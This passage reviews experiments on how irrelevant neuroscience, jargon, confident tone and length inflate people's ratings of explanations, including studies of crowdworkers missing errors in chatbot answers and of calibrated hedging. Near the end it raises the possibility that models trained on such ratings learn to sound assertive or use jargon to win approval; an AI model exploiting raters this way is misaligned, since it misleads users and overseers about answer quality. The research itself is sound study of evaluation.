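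| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, natural science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically reliable in the last two fields and overall. More experience reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics probably helped, as training in neuroscience did in the 2008 study. But Eriksson did not test mathematical skill, and people who choose technical degrees may differ in other ways.

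This experiment comes closer than the neuroscience studies to a pure test of wording that readers cannot understand. The symbols referred to nothing else in the abstract, so nobody could have learned anything from them. Readers might still have credited the authors with extra work.

### Text and pictures

Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that pictures of the brain make research look more credible. In their experiments, readers rated the scientific reasoning in neuroscience articles more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no image.

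That result has not held up. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants. When the team combined its data with the original results, the image added about 0.07 points on a four-point scale. The team did reproduce the effect of neuroscience text, so its participants were not immune to neuroscience in general.

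BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the brain image may have added nothing because the article already contained persuasive language about the brain. The first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fits this idea. A neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, and adding a brain scan raised them by only another 0.05. Because the scan never appeared without the sentence, the experiment cannot show what a picture would do alone. Chatbot answers are mostly text, so the effect of neuroscience wording, which is the more dependable of the two, also matters more for rating them.

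### How large and how consistent the effect is

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin. It pooled 60 experiments on text and images from 28 publications and left out expert participants. On average, including neuroscience raised ratings and similar judgements by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a normal curve, material with neuroscience gets a higher rating than material without it about 57% of the time. The corresponding figure for repeated statements was about 60%.

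The results varied widely, and differences between the experiments, beyond chance, accounted for about 87% of the variation. The effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. Without eight outlying experiments, the estimate fell to 0.20 and the plausible range narrowed to 0.00 to 0.40. The published literature contained few small experiments with weak results, which suggests that some were never published. Bennett and McLaughlin found four relevant unpublished studies, only one of which had a significant result, and warned that the true average may be lower than their estimate.

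Their average also combines good and circular explanations, so it cannot show whether neuroscience narrows the gap between them. Väth and colleagues examined this directly in a preregistered online study with 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Participants rated up to four explanations, one of each type, and the neuroscience always appeared in its own sentence.

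Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Experts rated circular explanations lower with it than without it. As in the 2015 experiments, the study found no reliable evidence that the effect depended on the quality of the explanation. However, the researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference in the effect between good and circular explanations. Ratings also varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and circular explanations, so a study that uses only a few items can easily mislead.

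The classroom experiment in the same paper used only the curse-of-knowledge item. Each of 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one version of it between 2008 and 2022. The neuroscience sentence lowered ratings of the good explanation by about half a point on a five-point scale and hardly changed ratings of the circular one. Results varied a great deal between classes, and the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. Online participants with similar levels of education responded to this item in much the same way.

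Irrelevant neuroscience has raised the ratings of good explanations in some studies and lowered them in others. In the original study, it lowered them among experts and made no difference among novices. In the classroom, it gave the circular explanation little or no help but made the good one less attractive, which narrowed the gap between them.

### Comparisons and questions about satisfaction

Two results reported by Bennett and McLaughlin are directly relevant to how people rate model answers. The effect of neuroscience was larger when each participant saw material both with and without it (0.28) than when each saw only one kind. They also cite an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues in which a brain image raised ratings by about 0.5 standard deviations if participants had already seen a version without it, but had no effect if the image came first.

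This suggests that comparing model answers side by side may be more vulnerable to this effect than scoring them one at a time. The experiments don't match side-by-side comparison exactly, because participants in many of them never compared two explanations of the same finding. The students in Fernandez-Duque's experiments, for instance, read each finding only once.

In a 2015 experiment, Weisberg and colleagues showed about 260 people a good and a circular explanation of the same finding. Participants chose the more satisfying one or said that both were equal. They chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did.

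People could still recognise the better explanation when both contained neuroscience, much as a bonus for wording cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model when both answers have it. They chose the better explanation less often when only the worse, circular one contained neuroscience. The researchers counted "both are equal" as a failure to choose the good explanation, so these figures do not show how often people preferred the circular one. The drop came mainly from the students. Among the online workers, the difference between having neuroscience in neither explanation and having it only in the circular one was not significant.

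Participants also gave reasons for their choices. In the groups that saw any neuroscience, 58% of the reasons mentioned the brain, and in 84% of those the participant counted it in the explanation's favour. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another objected that naming the frontal lobe only says where the processing occurs. The students in the rhyme experiment, by contrast, all denied that rhyme makes a proverb more accurate. Many people who favour explanations with neuroscience do so knowingly and think the reason is sound, so telling them to ignore a misleading feeling may not help, and they would need to learn why the information is irrelevant.

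Bennett and McLaughlin also found that neuroscience had a larger effect on how satisfying people found a text, and on how well they thought they understood it, than on how convincing they found it or on their verdicts as mock jurors. They had not planned this comparison, and it is between experiments with different materials, so it is weaker evidence than a study in which the same readers answered both kinds of question. But it fits an earlier study by Ikeda and colleagues, in which neuroscience increased people's confidence that they had understood a text but not their measured understanding.

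Raters who say which of two chatbot answers is better overall are probably judging how satisfying the answers are more than whether they are convincing. If so, general preference ratings may be more prone to this kind of inflation than ratings of whether a particular claim is convincing.

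## Jargon in circular and complete explanations

The neuroscience experiments provide little evidence about jargon itself, but Cruz and Lombrozo tested it directly in nine preregistered online experiments with 6,698 members of the public. They varied how complete an explanation was, whether it contained jargon, and whether the jargon was added to the plain text or replaced part of it.

### From restatement to mechanism

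One question was why some candy gives off light when it is crushed. The plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", which only repeats the observation. The complete explanation gave the steps: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy, and this energy can be absorbed and then released as visible light.

A minimal explanation falls between a circular one and a complete one, mentioning a mechanism without describing it. For example, the minimal explanation of why scented candles would cause bladder cancer referred to "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in uncontrolled cell replication.

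The researchers added jargon to the circular candy explanation by inserting a clause about colliding "charged leptons" and describing the light as electromagnetic waves. For the version with substituted jargon, they removed the crushed candy and wrote, "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Substituted texts were about as long as the plain ones, but adding jargon lengthened the circular explanations from 10–15 words to 20–22.

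Study 1A tested circular explanations, Study 1B minimal ones and Study 1C complete ones, each with about 730 participants. Each participant read about three topics (candy, candles and the crystals known as wine diamonds), one in plain words, one with added jargon and one with substituted jargon. They rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating for plain text and how many points jargon raised or lowered it.

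| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Chance could explain the changes of 0.10 or less, but not the larger ones. Jargon raised satisfaction only with circular explanations. When jargon replaced plain words in these explanations, readers found them harder to follow but more satisfying.

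Without jargon, complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher than circular ones. The gap was 0.83 when jargon was added to both and 0.80 when jargon was substituted. Different people rated the circular and the complete explanations, so these comparisons are rough, but jargon seems to have removed about half of the difference. Plain complete explanations averaged only 4.40 out of 7, so the gap did not shrink because ratings had reached the top of the scale. Jargon did not reverse the order, though, since circular explanations with added jargon averaged about 3.5, still below plain minimal ones.

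Added jargon may have raised ratings partly by making the explanations longer, since Weisberg and colleagues found that empty padding also raises ratings. Length cannot be the whole cause, because jargon also raised ratings when it replaced existing words without lengthening the text.

Complete explanations with substituted jargon may partly deserve their lower ratings. In the candle text, "dangerous chemicals" became "aromatic hydrocarbons", so a reader who does not know the term no longer learns that the chemicals are dangerous. Added jargon leaves most of the plain wording in place, which may be why it did little to lower satisfaction.

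Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading*, write that scientists addressing the public face a familiar choice between technical language, which conveys precision and authority, and simpler language, which is clearer. For complete explanations, these results mostly favour simpler language, since jargon made the text harder to follow and no more satisfying.

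### Why readers like what they cannot follow

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation when it is in plain language, but assume that an authoritative technical term fills it. Someone who reads that burning candles changes "base excision repair mechanisms" supposes that these mechanisms, whatever they are, connect candles with cancer. A complete explanation has little or no gap for the term to fill.

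The idea appeared earlier in research on names. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep), and the chorus applauds. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) gave 160 online workers similar explanations of odd behaviour. In one story, Randy takes a painting from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to. Some participants read that he tends to imitate people and obey commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", a tendency to do exactly the same things. Participants found explanations with the invented name more satisfying.

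In a later experiment, Giffin and colleagues stated outright in both versions that a condition caused the behaviour, and the name no longer made a difference. The name had probably helped earlier because readers took it as a sign of a hidden cause.

A label can make a circular explanation seem better, and knowing what the label means may not prevent this. For example, it is circular to say that an archaeologist could speak many languages "because he was a polyglot." Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, found that people judged explanations of this kind less harshly than open tautologies, whether or not they knew the label's meaning.

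Cruz and Lombrozo tested the gap-filling account in Study 2A, which combined circular and complete explanations in one experiment with 1,014 participants and five topics. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was and how large its gaps were. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with complete ones almost unchanged (−0.04). It also made the gaps in circular explanations seem smaller, with a weaker effect for complete ones.

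The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part associated with an intermediate judgement and the rest. For circular explanations, 0.48 points of the gain in satisfaction were associated with smaller perceived gaps and 0.37 points were not. This fits the account but does not prove that smaller perceived gaps caused the gain. Participants answered the two questions consecutively on the same page, so a good overall impression of the text could have affected both answers.

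Some of the real jargon also carried information. Electrons are charged leptons, so a reader who knows some physics could take the circular candy explanation as a hint about static electricity. Study 2B ruled this out by replacing the real jargon with invented words. In an explanation of why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis".

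The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying with invented terms than without them. Of this gain, 0.32 points was associated with smaller gaps, and the remaining 0.10 was too small to distinguish from zero. The total gain was about half the gain from real jargon in Study 2A. This comparison is only suggestive because the participants differed, but real terms may give readers something that invented ones cannot, even if it is only a sense of having seen them before.

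Study 2C used mock social media posts, some with invented words. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) reproduces one that mentions the spark from crunched candy and continues, with the invented word "plotens", "That's because, when candy plotens are crushed, this can result in visible light". Participants first saw two other posts for comparison, one with jargon and one without. Then 510 rated a post with an invented term and 502 rated one without.

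The posts with and without jargon were almost the same length, and Cruz and Lombrozo dropped an earlier question about how "jargony" the text was, which could have drawn attention to the manipulation. Satisfaction rose by about 0.29 points, and all of the rise was associated with smaller perceived gaps. This is less than half the effect of added jargon in Study 1A, and it is probably the better estimate of how much one meaningless word can raise satisfaction with a short text.

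### Apparent expertise

In Study 2A, jargon made the writer seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, though the effect was stronger for circular ones. But jargon increased satisfaction only with circular explanations, so people's greater satisfaction with what experts tell them may not fully explain its effect.

In Studies 1A and 1C, substituting jargon into circular explanations lowered their comprehensibility by 0.48 points, and adding jargon to complete explanations lowered theirs by a similar amount, 0.55. Yet satisfaction rose by 0.40 for the circular explanations and did not rise for the complete ones. These results count against one possible defence of the expertise account, that jargon also benefited complete explanations but made them harder to read, which cancelled the benefit.

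The effect of jargon may still depend on readers believing that the explainer is an expert. A reader who suspects a bluff has no reason to assume that "plotens" stands for anything, and Cruz and Lombrozo expect more sceptical or better-informed people to respond differently.

In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors judged testimony from expert witnesses. A more satisfying explanation of the same conclusion made the witness seem more expert, but the witness's education and experience hardly affected how satisfying jurors found the explanation. Jurors who thought the witness more expert were also more likely to reach a verdict in line with the testimony.

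### Two ways to expose the gap

If readers are satisfied because they assume that jargon fills a gap, a task that reveals the gap should lower their ratings. In Study 3A, participants rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. For the candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. Each of the 1,026 participants did this once with a plain explanation and once with one that had added jargon. About half saw only circular explanations, and the rest saw only complete ones.

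In Study 3B, 512 participants read and rated four circular explanations, two of them with jargon. They then explained all four topics in their own words and rated the original explanations again. Psychologists use a similar task to expose the illusion of explanatory depth, but these participants had just read an explanation.

Cruz and Lombrozo report the average effect of jargon across the two ratings and how much the effect changed between them. For circular explanations in Study 3A, the average effect was 0.75 and the change was −0.41, so the effect fell from about 0.96 (0.75 + 0.205) before the question to about 0.55 (0.75 − 0.205) after it. In Study 3B, the average was 0.81 and the change was −0.55.

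| Task | Jargon effect before | Jargon effect after | Share remaining | Change in ratings with jargon | Change in ratings without jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question (3A) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 57% | −0.22 | +0.19 |
| Writing an explanation (3B) | 1.09 | 0.54 | 49% | −0.42 | +0.13 |

About half the jargon effect remained after either task. In Study 3A, nearly half of the reduction came from higher ratings for the plain circular explanations, which were no better than before. Perhaps people who had just struggled with a question became more lenient towards a plain attempt at an answer. Writing an explanation lowered the jargon-inflated ratings more, but still by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

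Neither study included a group that simply rated the explanations twice, so part of the change may have come from rating them again. The complete explanations in Study 3A provide a partial comparison. For these, the effect of jargon changed by −0.16, compared with −0.41 for circular explanations. Chance could explain both the −0.16 change and the difference between the two changes, so it is uncertain whether the question affects circular explanations in particular. The question also repeated the jargon ("specifically, in base excision repair") for participants who had read it, which may have made the question harder for them.

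In Study 3A, jargon also raised satisfaction with complete explanations, a small exception to the overall pattern. Averaged over both ratings, the increase was 0.13 points, which was statistically reliable but far smaller than the 0.75 points for circular explanations.

Writing an explanation had a larger effect on how people judged their own ability. Before writing, participants in Study 3B predicted how good another person would find their explanation, and their predictions were 0.83 points higher for topics they had read about with jargon. When they rated their explanations after writing them, this advantage fell to 0.23 points, or 28% of its original size. People who discover that they cannot explain a subject may therefore still give the original text much of the credit they gave it before.

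### What people wrote afterwards

Cruz and Lombrozo also examined what participants had written. They kept 374 of the 512 writers, leaving out those who had copied from the internet or a language model, referred to the explanation they had read, refused to answer, or said they didn't know. Of the explanations the remaining participants wrote after reading jargon, 77.7% contained no jargon. One of the researchers coded the texts, and a second coder who did not know the conditions agreed in 92.7% of a sample. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance. Leaving out people who said they didn't know may also have removed some of those who learned most from trying to explain.

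People who used no jargon in their explanations had started out about as confident as those who used some, but they rated their own explanations lower after writing them. Writing therefore reduced confidence most among people who had read the technical terms but could not produce them.

In Study 4, each of 421 new participants read four explanations by one of these writers and rated their quality. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after reading plain text. Explanations that dropped the jargon scored only 0.14 points higher than the plain-text ones, a difference that chance could explain. Nobody assigned the writers to keep or drop the jargon, so those who kept it may also have written better explanations in other ways.

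Cruz and Lombrozo had made a preregistered prediction that reading jargon would make writers overestimate how well others would rate their work. Instead, writers underestimated their scores in every condition. In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers tested whether writers who expected higher scores tended to get them. The table shows the correlations between expected and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

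| What the writer read and wrote | Before writing | After writing |
|---|---|---|
| Read plain text | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon and kept it | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Read jargon and dropped it | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The people who went on to drop the jargon were the only group whose expectations before writing were not reliably related to their later scores. After they had written something, the two were related, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.16, so expectations accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The researchers also made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, which increases the risk of a chance finding.

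Other laypeople gave the scores in Study 4, and jargon may have influenced their judgements too. A writer whose expectations matched the scores had predicted how much the explanation would impress lay readers, but did not necessarily know whether it was right.

### Whether it is reasonable to trust jargon

Cruz and Lombrozo call the higher ratings inflated because they do not reliably track the quality of the explanation, but argue that giving them need not be irrational. Nobody can learn every science, and people routinely depend on what others know. A reader who does not understand "base excision repair" can treat the term as a placeholder for something that biologists understand. Technical terms can also suggest that a phenomenon has an underlying cause, belongs to a larger body of theory, or is complicated. Lombrozo told Horizons that in many cases jargon "can be a good cue to expertise".

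Jargon may also encourage sensible caution. In Studies 1A to 1C, it made readers more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Cruz and Lombrozo listed this among jargon's detrimental effects in an earlier conference abstract, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (2024). In the full paper a year later, they called it arguably beneficial, since most laypeople are poorly equipped to judge scientific explanations alone.

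The argument is a persuasive defence of readers who use jargon to decide whom to ask, but a weaker defence of those who give the explanation a high rating. Someone who infers from a technical term that a mechanism exists may well be right, but a circular explanation still hasn't described that mechanism. If the term is invented, as "plotens" is, nobody understands it.

How well jargon indicates expertise also depends on why people use it. *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication* (Brown, Anicich and Galinsky, 2020) analysed 64,000 dissertations and found more jargon in the titles of those from lower-status universities. In experiments, giving people lower status made them use more jargon. These results show that people use technical terms partly to impress, and a reader cannot easily tell when they are doing so. They do not show that jargon is a sign of ignorance, because low status is not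 the same as low competence.

Trust in an author can make the problem worse. Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that readers often judge an admired thinker's writing profound when they have failed to understand it, and that this overappreciation can reinforce itself as it spreads through a population. Cruz and Lombrozo found their effect in short texts about candy and landfills, without any famous author.

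### How far the results extend

These findings come from only a few topics, three in Studies 1A to 1C and five in the later studies, all chosen because most people would not know the explanation. The participants were laypeople from a single recruitment website. Training might protect people, as it seemed to protect neuroscience experts from irrelevant neuroscience, but there is some evidence against assuming so. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian and Sloman, 2020) reports that experts as well as laypeople found circular diagnostic labels explanatory when the labels were in common use. An everyday example of such an explanation is "I can't sleep because I have insomnia."

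Participants also never saw a circular and a complete explanation of the same phenomenon side by side, whereas raters of model answers often compare answers this way. Seeing a complete answer in plain words might help raters notice that a technical one is circular. The experiments measured opinions of explanations and did not test whether people acted on them.

None of the explanations Cruz and Lombrozo tested came from a language model. They suspect that models could learn people's preference for jargon and use jargon by default, and that such answers might lead people to stop looking for information too early, but they tested neither idea. Their circular explanations were a sentence or two long and contained almost nothing but the restatement. A poor chatbot answer more often runs to several paragraphs, with some steps sound and others missing or wrong. Cruz and Lombrozo think readers might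 also let jargon make up for weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism, which would make the effect relevant to many more answers than strictly circular ones.

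## Tone, complexity and length in model answers

Chatbot answers usually run longer than the explanations that Cruz and Lombrozo tested, and their errors are harder to spot than a restated question. Hosking and colleagues studied such answers, using hidden instructions to make five models write cautiously or with authority, and in simple or complex language. They also collected answers without any such instruction. The models, which were Llama 2 13B Chat, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two sizes of Cohere's Command, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. All five date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current models, so their error rates are out of date, but the way raters react to tone has probably changed less.

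### Missed errors in assertive answers

One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A model told to sound authoritative might also make more mistakes, so the researchers marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

They then excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common. A refusal contains little that could be factually wrong, and raters tended to mark refusals as irrelevant and badly formatted. Keeping them would have mixed the effect of a cautious tone with the effect of not answering. The researchers reached much the same conclusions with refusals included.

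The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group saw a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors whatever the wording, but they missed the most in authoritative answers. They rated authoritative answers as more accurate than cautious ones, although the researchers found twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. Crowdworkers also under-reported answers that misrepresented the request, marking 2.6% of authoritative answers where the researchers marked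 19.3%.

The researchers' rates come from 300 answers across five conditions, or about 60 per condition, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 answers with errors. With so few answers, it is uncertain how much the instructions changed the true error rate. The crowdworkers' rates, which come from about five times as many answers, fell as the tone became more assertive.

Raters' general impression of an answer may affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A confident tone could create a good first impression that similarly raises ratings of factuality.

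Hidden instructions change content as well as tone, however. When asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one Command model gave directions for ordinary gin. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) controlled content more tightly by changing only the words that signal certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 crowdworkers read one explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, of whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. In most of the explanations, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

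When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50.4% of readers said yes if the explanation was hedged, 47.0% if it was neutral and 40.5% if it was confident. These figures seem to include explanations without errors, because readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones, which is higher than all three. Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore come from fewer false alarms. The effect of tone was largest when the explanation was missing a step, which was also the flaw readers found hardest to notice.

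Tone hardly changed how much readers agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. On a seven-point scale, readers who noticed an error in a flawed explanation rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average, and those who missed one rated it at 3.12. Even if noticing the error caused that whole difference, a fall of 6.5 percentage points in error reports would raise average trust by only about 0.07 points, which the experiment was too small to detect. Tone can therefore make mistakes harder to find without a visible change in overall ratings.

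A more assertive answer is not always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading a model's response. On a scale where 100 was the largest possible shift, people moved towards the model's position by an average of 10.6 after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after assertive ones. More people also reversed their position after neutral responses than after hedged ones, but assertive responses had no clear advantage over hedged ones in this respect.

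The researchers kept the neutral responses in the model's original wording but had a model work phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I can confidently say" into the other two kinds, so clumsier writing may account for part of the difference. The study also does not measure inflation. In the factual task, the model was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. Hedging those correct answers led people to make less use of good information.

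### Complex language and overall quality

Complex language did not have the same effect as an assertive tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the answers in simple language, 4.3% of those without an instruction and 4.4% of those in complex language, and the differences were not significant. The researchers found errors in fewer of the complex answers (18.6%) than the simple ones (25.0%). The gap between the crowdworkers' rate and the researchers' was slightly narrower for complex answers than for simple ones, but it should have been wider if technical wording hid factual errors from raters.

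This is the most direct evidence here on whether complex wording makes model answers seem more accurate, and it counts against that idea. It is weaker evidence that complex answers really are more accurate, because the difference between 18.6% and 25.0% is about four answers, and technical language may have made errors harder for the researchers to find too. Errors the researchers missed would not affect the crowdworkers' own rates, which barely changed.

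Complex wording seemed to hide repetition. Hosking and colleagues found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, but crowdworkers marked it in only 3.2%. For answers without an instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Readers may not notice when a point is repeated in different technical terms. This resembles the way jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, although the researchers did not test that connection.

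The results on factual errors are consistent with the experiments on jargon and satisfaction, because a reader can find an explanation more satisfying without thinking it contains fewer false statements. The hidden instruction asked for both long words and technical terms, so it did not isolate the effect of jargon.

Asking for assertive or complex answers slightly raised their overall quality scores, and cautious answers scored lowest. Across all the answers, quality correlated at 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with perceived complexity. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in quality that each rating could predict on its own, 46% for assertiveness and 28% for complexity. These shares overlap because assertive answers also tended to seem complex.

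Different people rated quality and tone, so the correlations can't come from raters giving an answer they liked high marks on every question. But the correlations could have causes other than tone directly affecting quality scores. Raters scored assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is likely to be more persuasive. Models may also hedge more when they have less to offer, as the recipe for the wrong gin suggests. The correlation of 0.68 therefore does not show how much an answer's quality score would rise if someone rewrote it more assertively.

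Whatever causes these correlations, developers who select answers by their quality scores will tend to select assertive and complex ones. This is one reason to ask whether training on such scores makes models more assertive. However, answers from the larger Command model were less assertive than Llama 2 answers with the same quality scores, so an answer can score well without being especially assertive.

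### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Raters who miss particular errors might still trust wrong answers less than right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can make this distinction. Its 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini (models from 2022 to 2024) and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The first two models answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

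The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave "true". Chatbot users do not normally see either number.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as all those between 80% and 90%. In each bin, they take the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

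$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *M* is the number of bins and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*. If someone gives 90% confidence to ten answers and 60% to another ten, and six in each group are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Good calibration does not mean that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who gives 60% to every answer, when 60% of them are right, has a calibration error of zero but has not separated any right answer from a wrong one. A second measure, the area under the curve or AUC, captures that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counted as half:

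$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows both measures for the models' own confidence, for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, and for people who read explanations whose wording matched the models' confidence.

| Model | AUC, model | AUC, people, ordinary wording | AUC, people, matched wording | ECE, model | ECE, people, ordinary wording | ECE, people, matched wording |
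|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

When people read ordinary explanations, they were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so their explanations left out useful information about their reliability. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not reliably better at spotting wrong answers.

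People were mostly too confident on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions could explain some of this, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual, and participants could not have known that. The selection lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55%, but it lowered PaLM 2's only from 51% to 50%, and people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2.

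In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with these phrases, even though the answer stayed the same. The researchers then simulated a model that expresses its confidence more accurately by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. People's AUC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, and their calibration error fell for all three models.

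Those gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still higher than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. Also, no participant saw only matched explanations, and people who did might learn to rely on the phrases more.

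Asking for a particular tone again changed the content. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to doubt its correct answer to a physics question in as few words as possible, it gave a bad argument against that answer and endorsed a different option. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 instead rewrote the original explanations to sound more or less certain. This kept the reasoning closer to the original, and the gains were similar, with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689.

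Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had learned when to doubt the model's answer but didn't know which answer was right. This matters less for raters, who can give a doubtful answer a low score without knowing the correct one.

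Hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges to exactly the turns of a joint task where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of these turns with hedges and 59% without. Acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (74% and 79%).

When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Acceptance fell by 16 points on wrong turns with hedges and by 18 points on correct turns overall. Chance could explain both drops, but there was no sign that people had become better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Wording can only convey a model's uncertainty, so it helps little when that uncertainty predicts errors poorly.

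### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words in all. Across the three models, people were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after none.

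Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that chance could explain. Longer explanations raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike. More reasons did not mean better reasons here, though readers may reasonably expect them to. Because the answer was identical in all three versions, the added confidence is a clear case of inflation.

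Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores also rose with length, until answers became repetitive. This is weaker evidence of inflation, because longer instructions or summaries may be more complete. The same problem arises when interpreting the effect of length in public votes.

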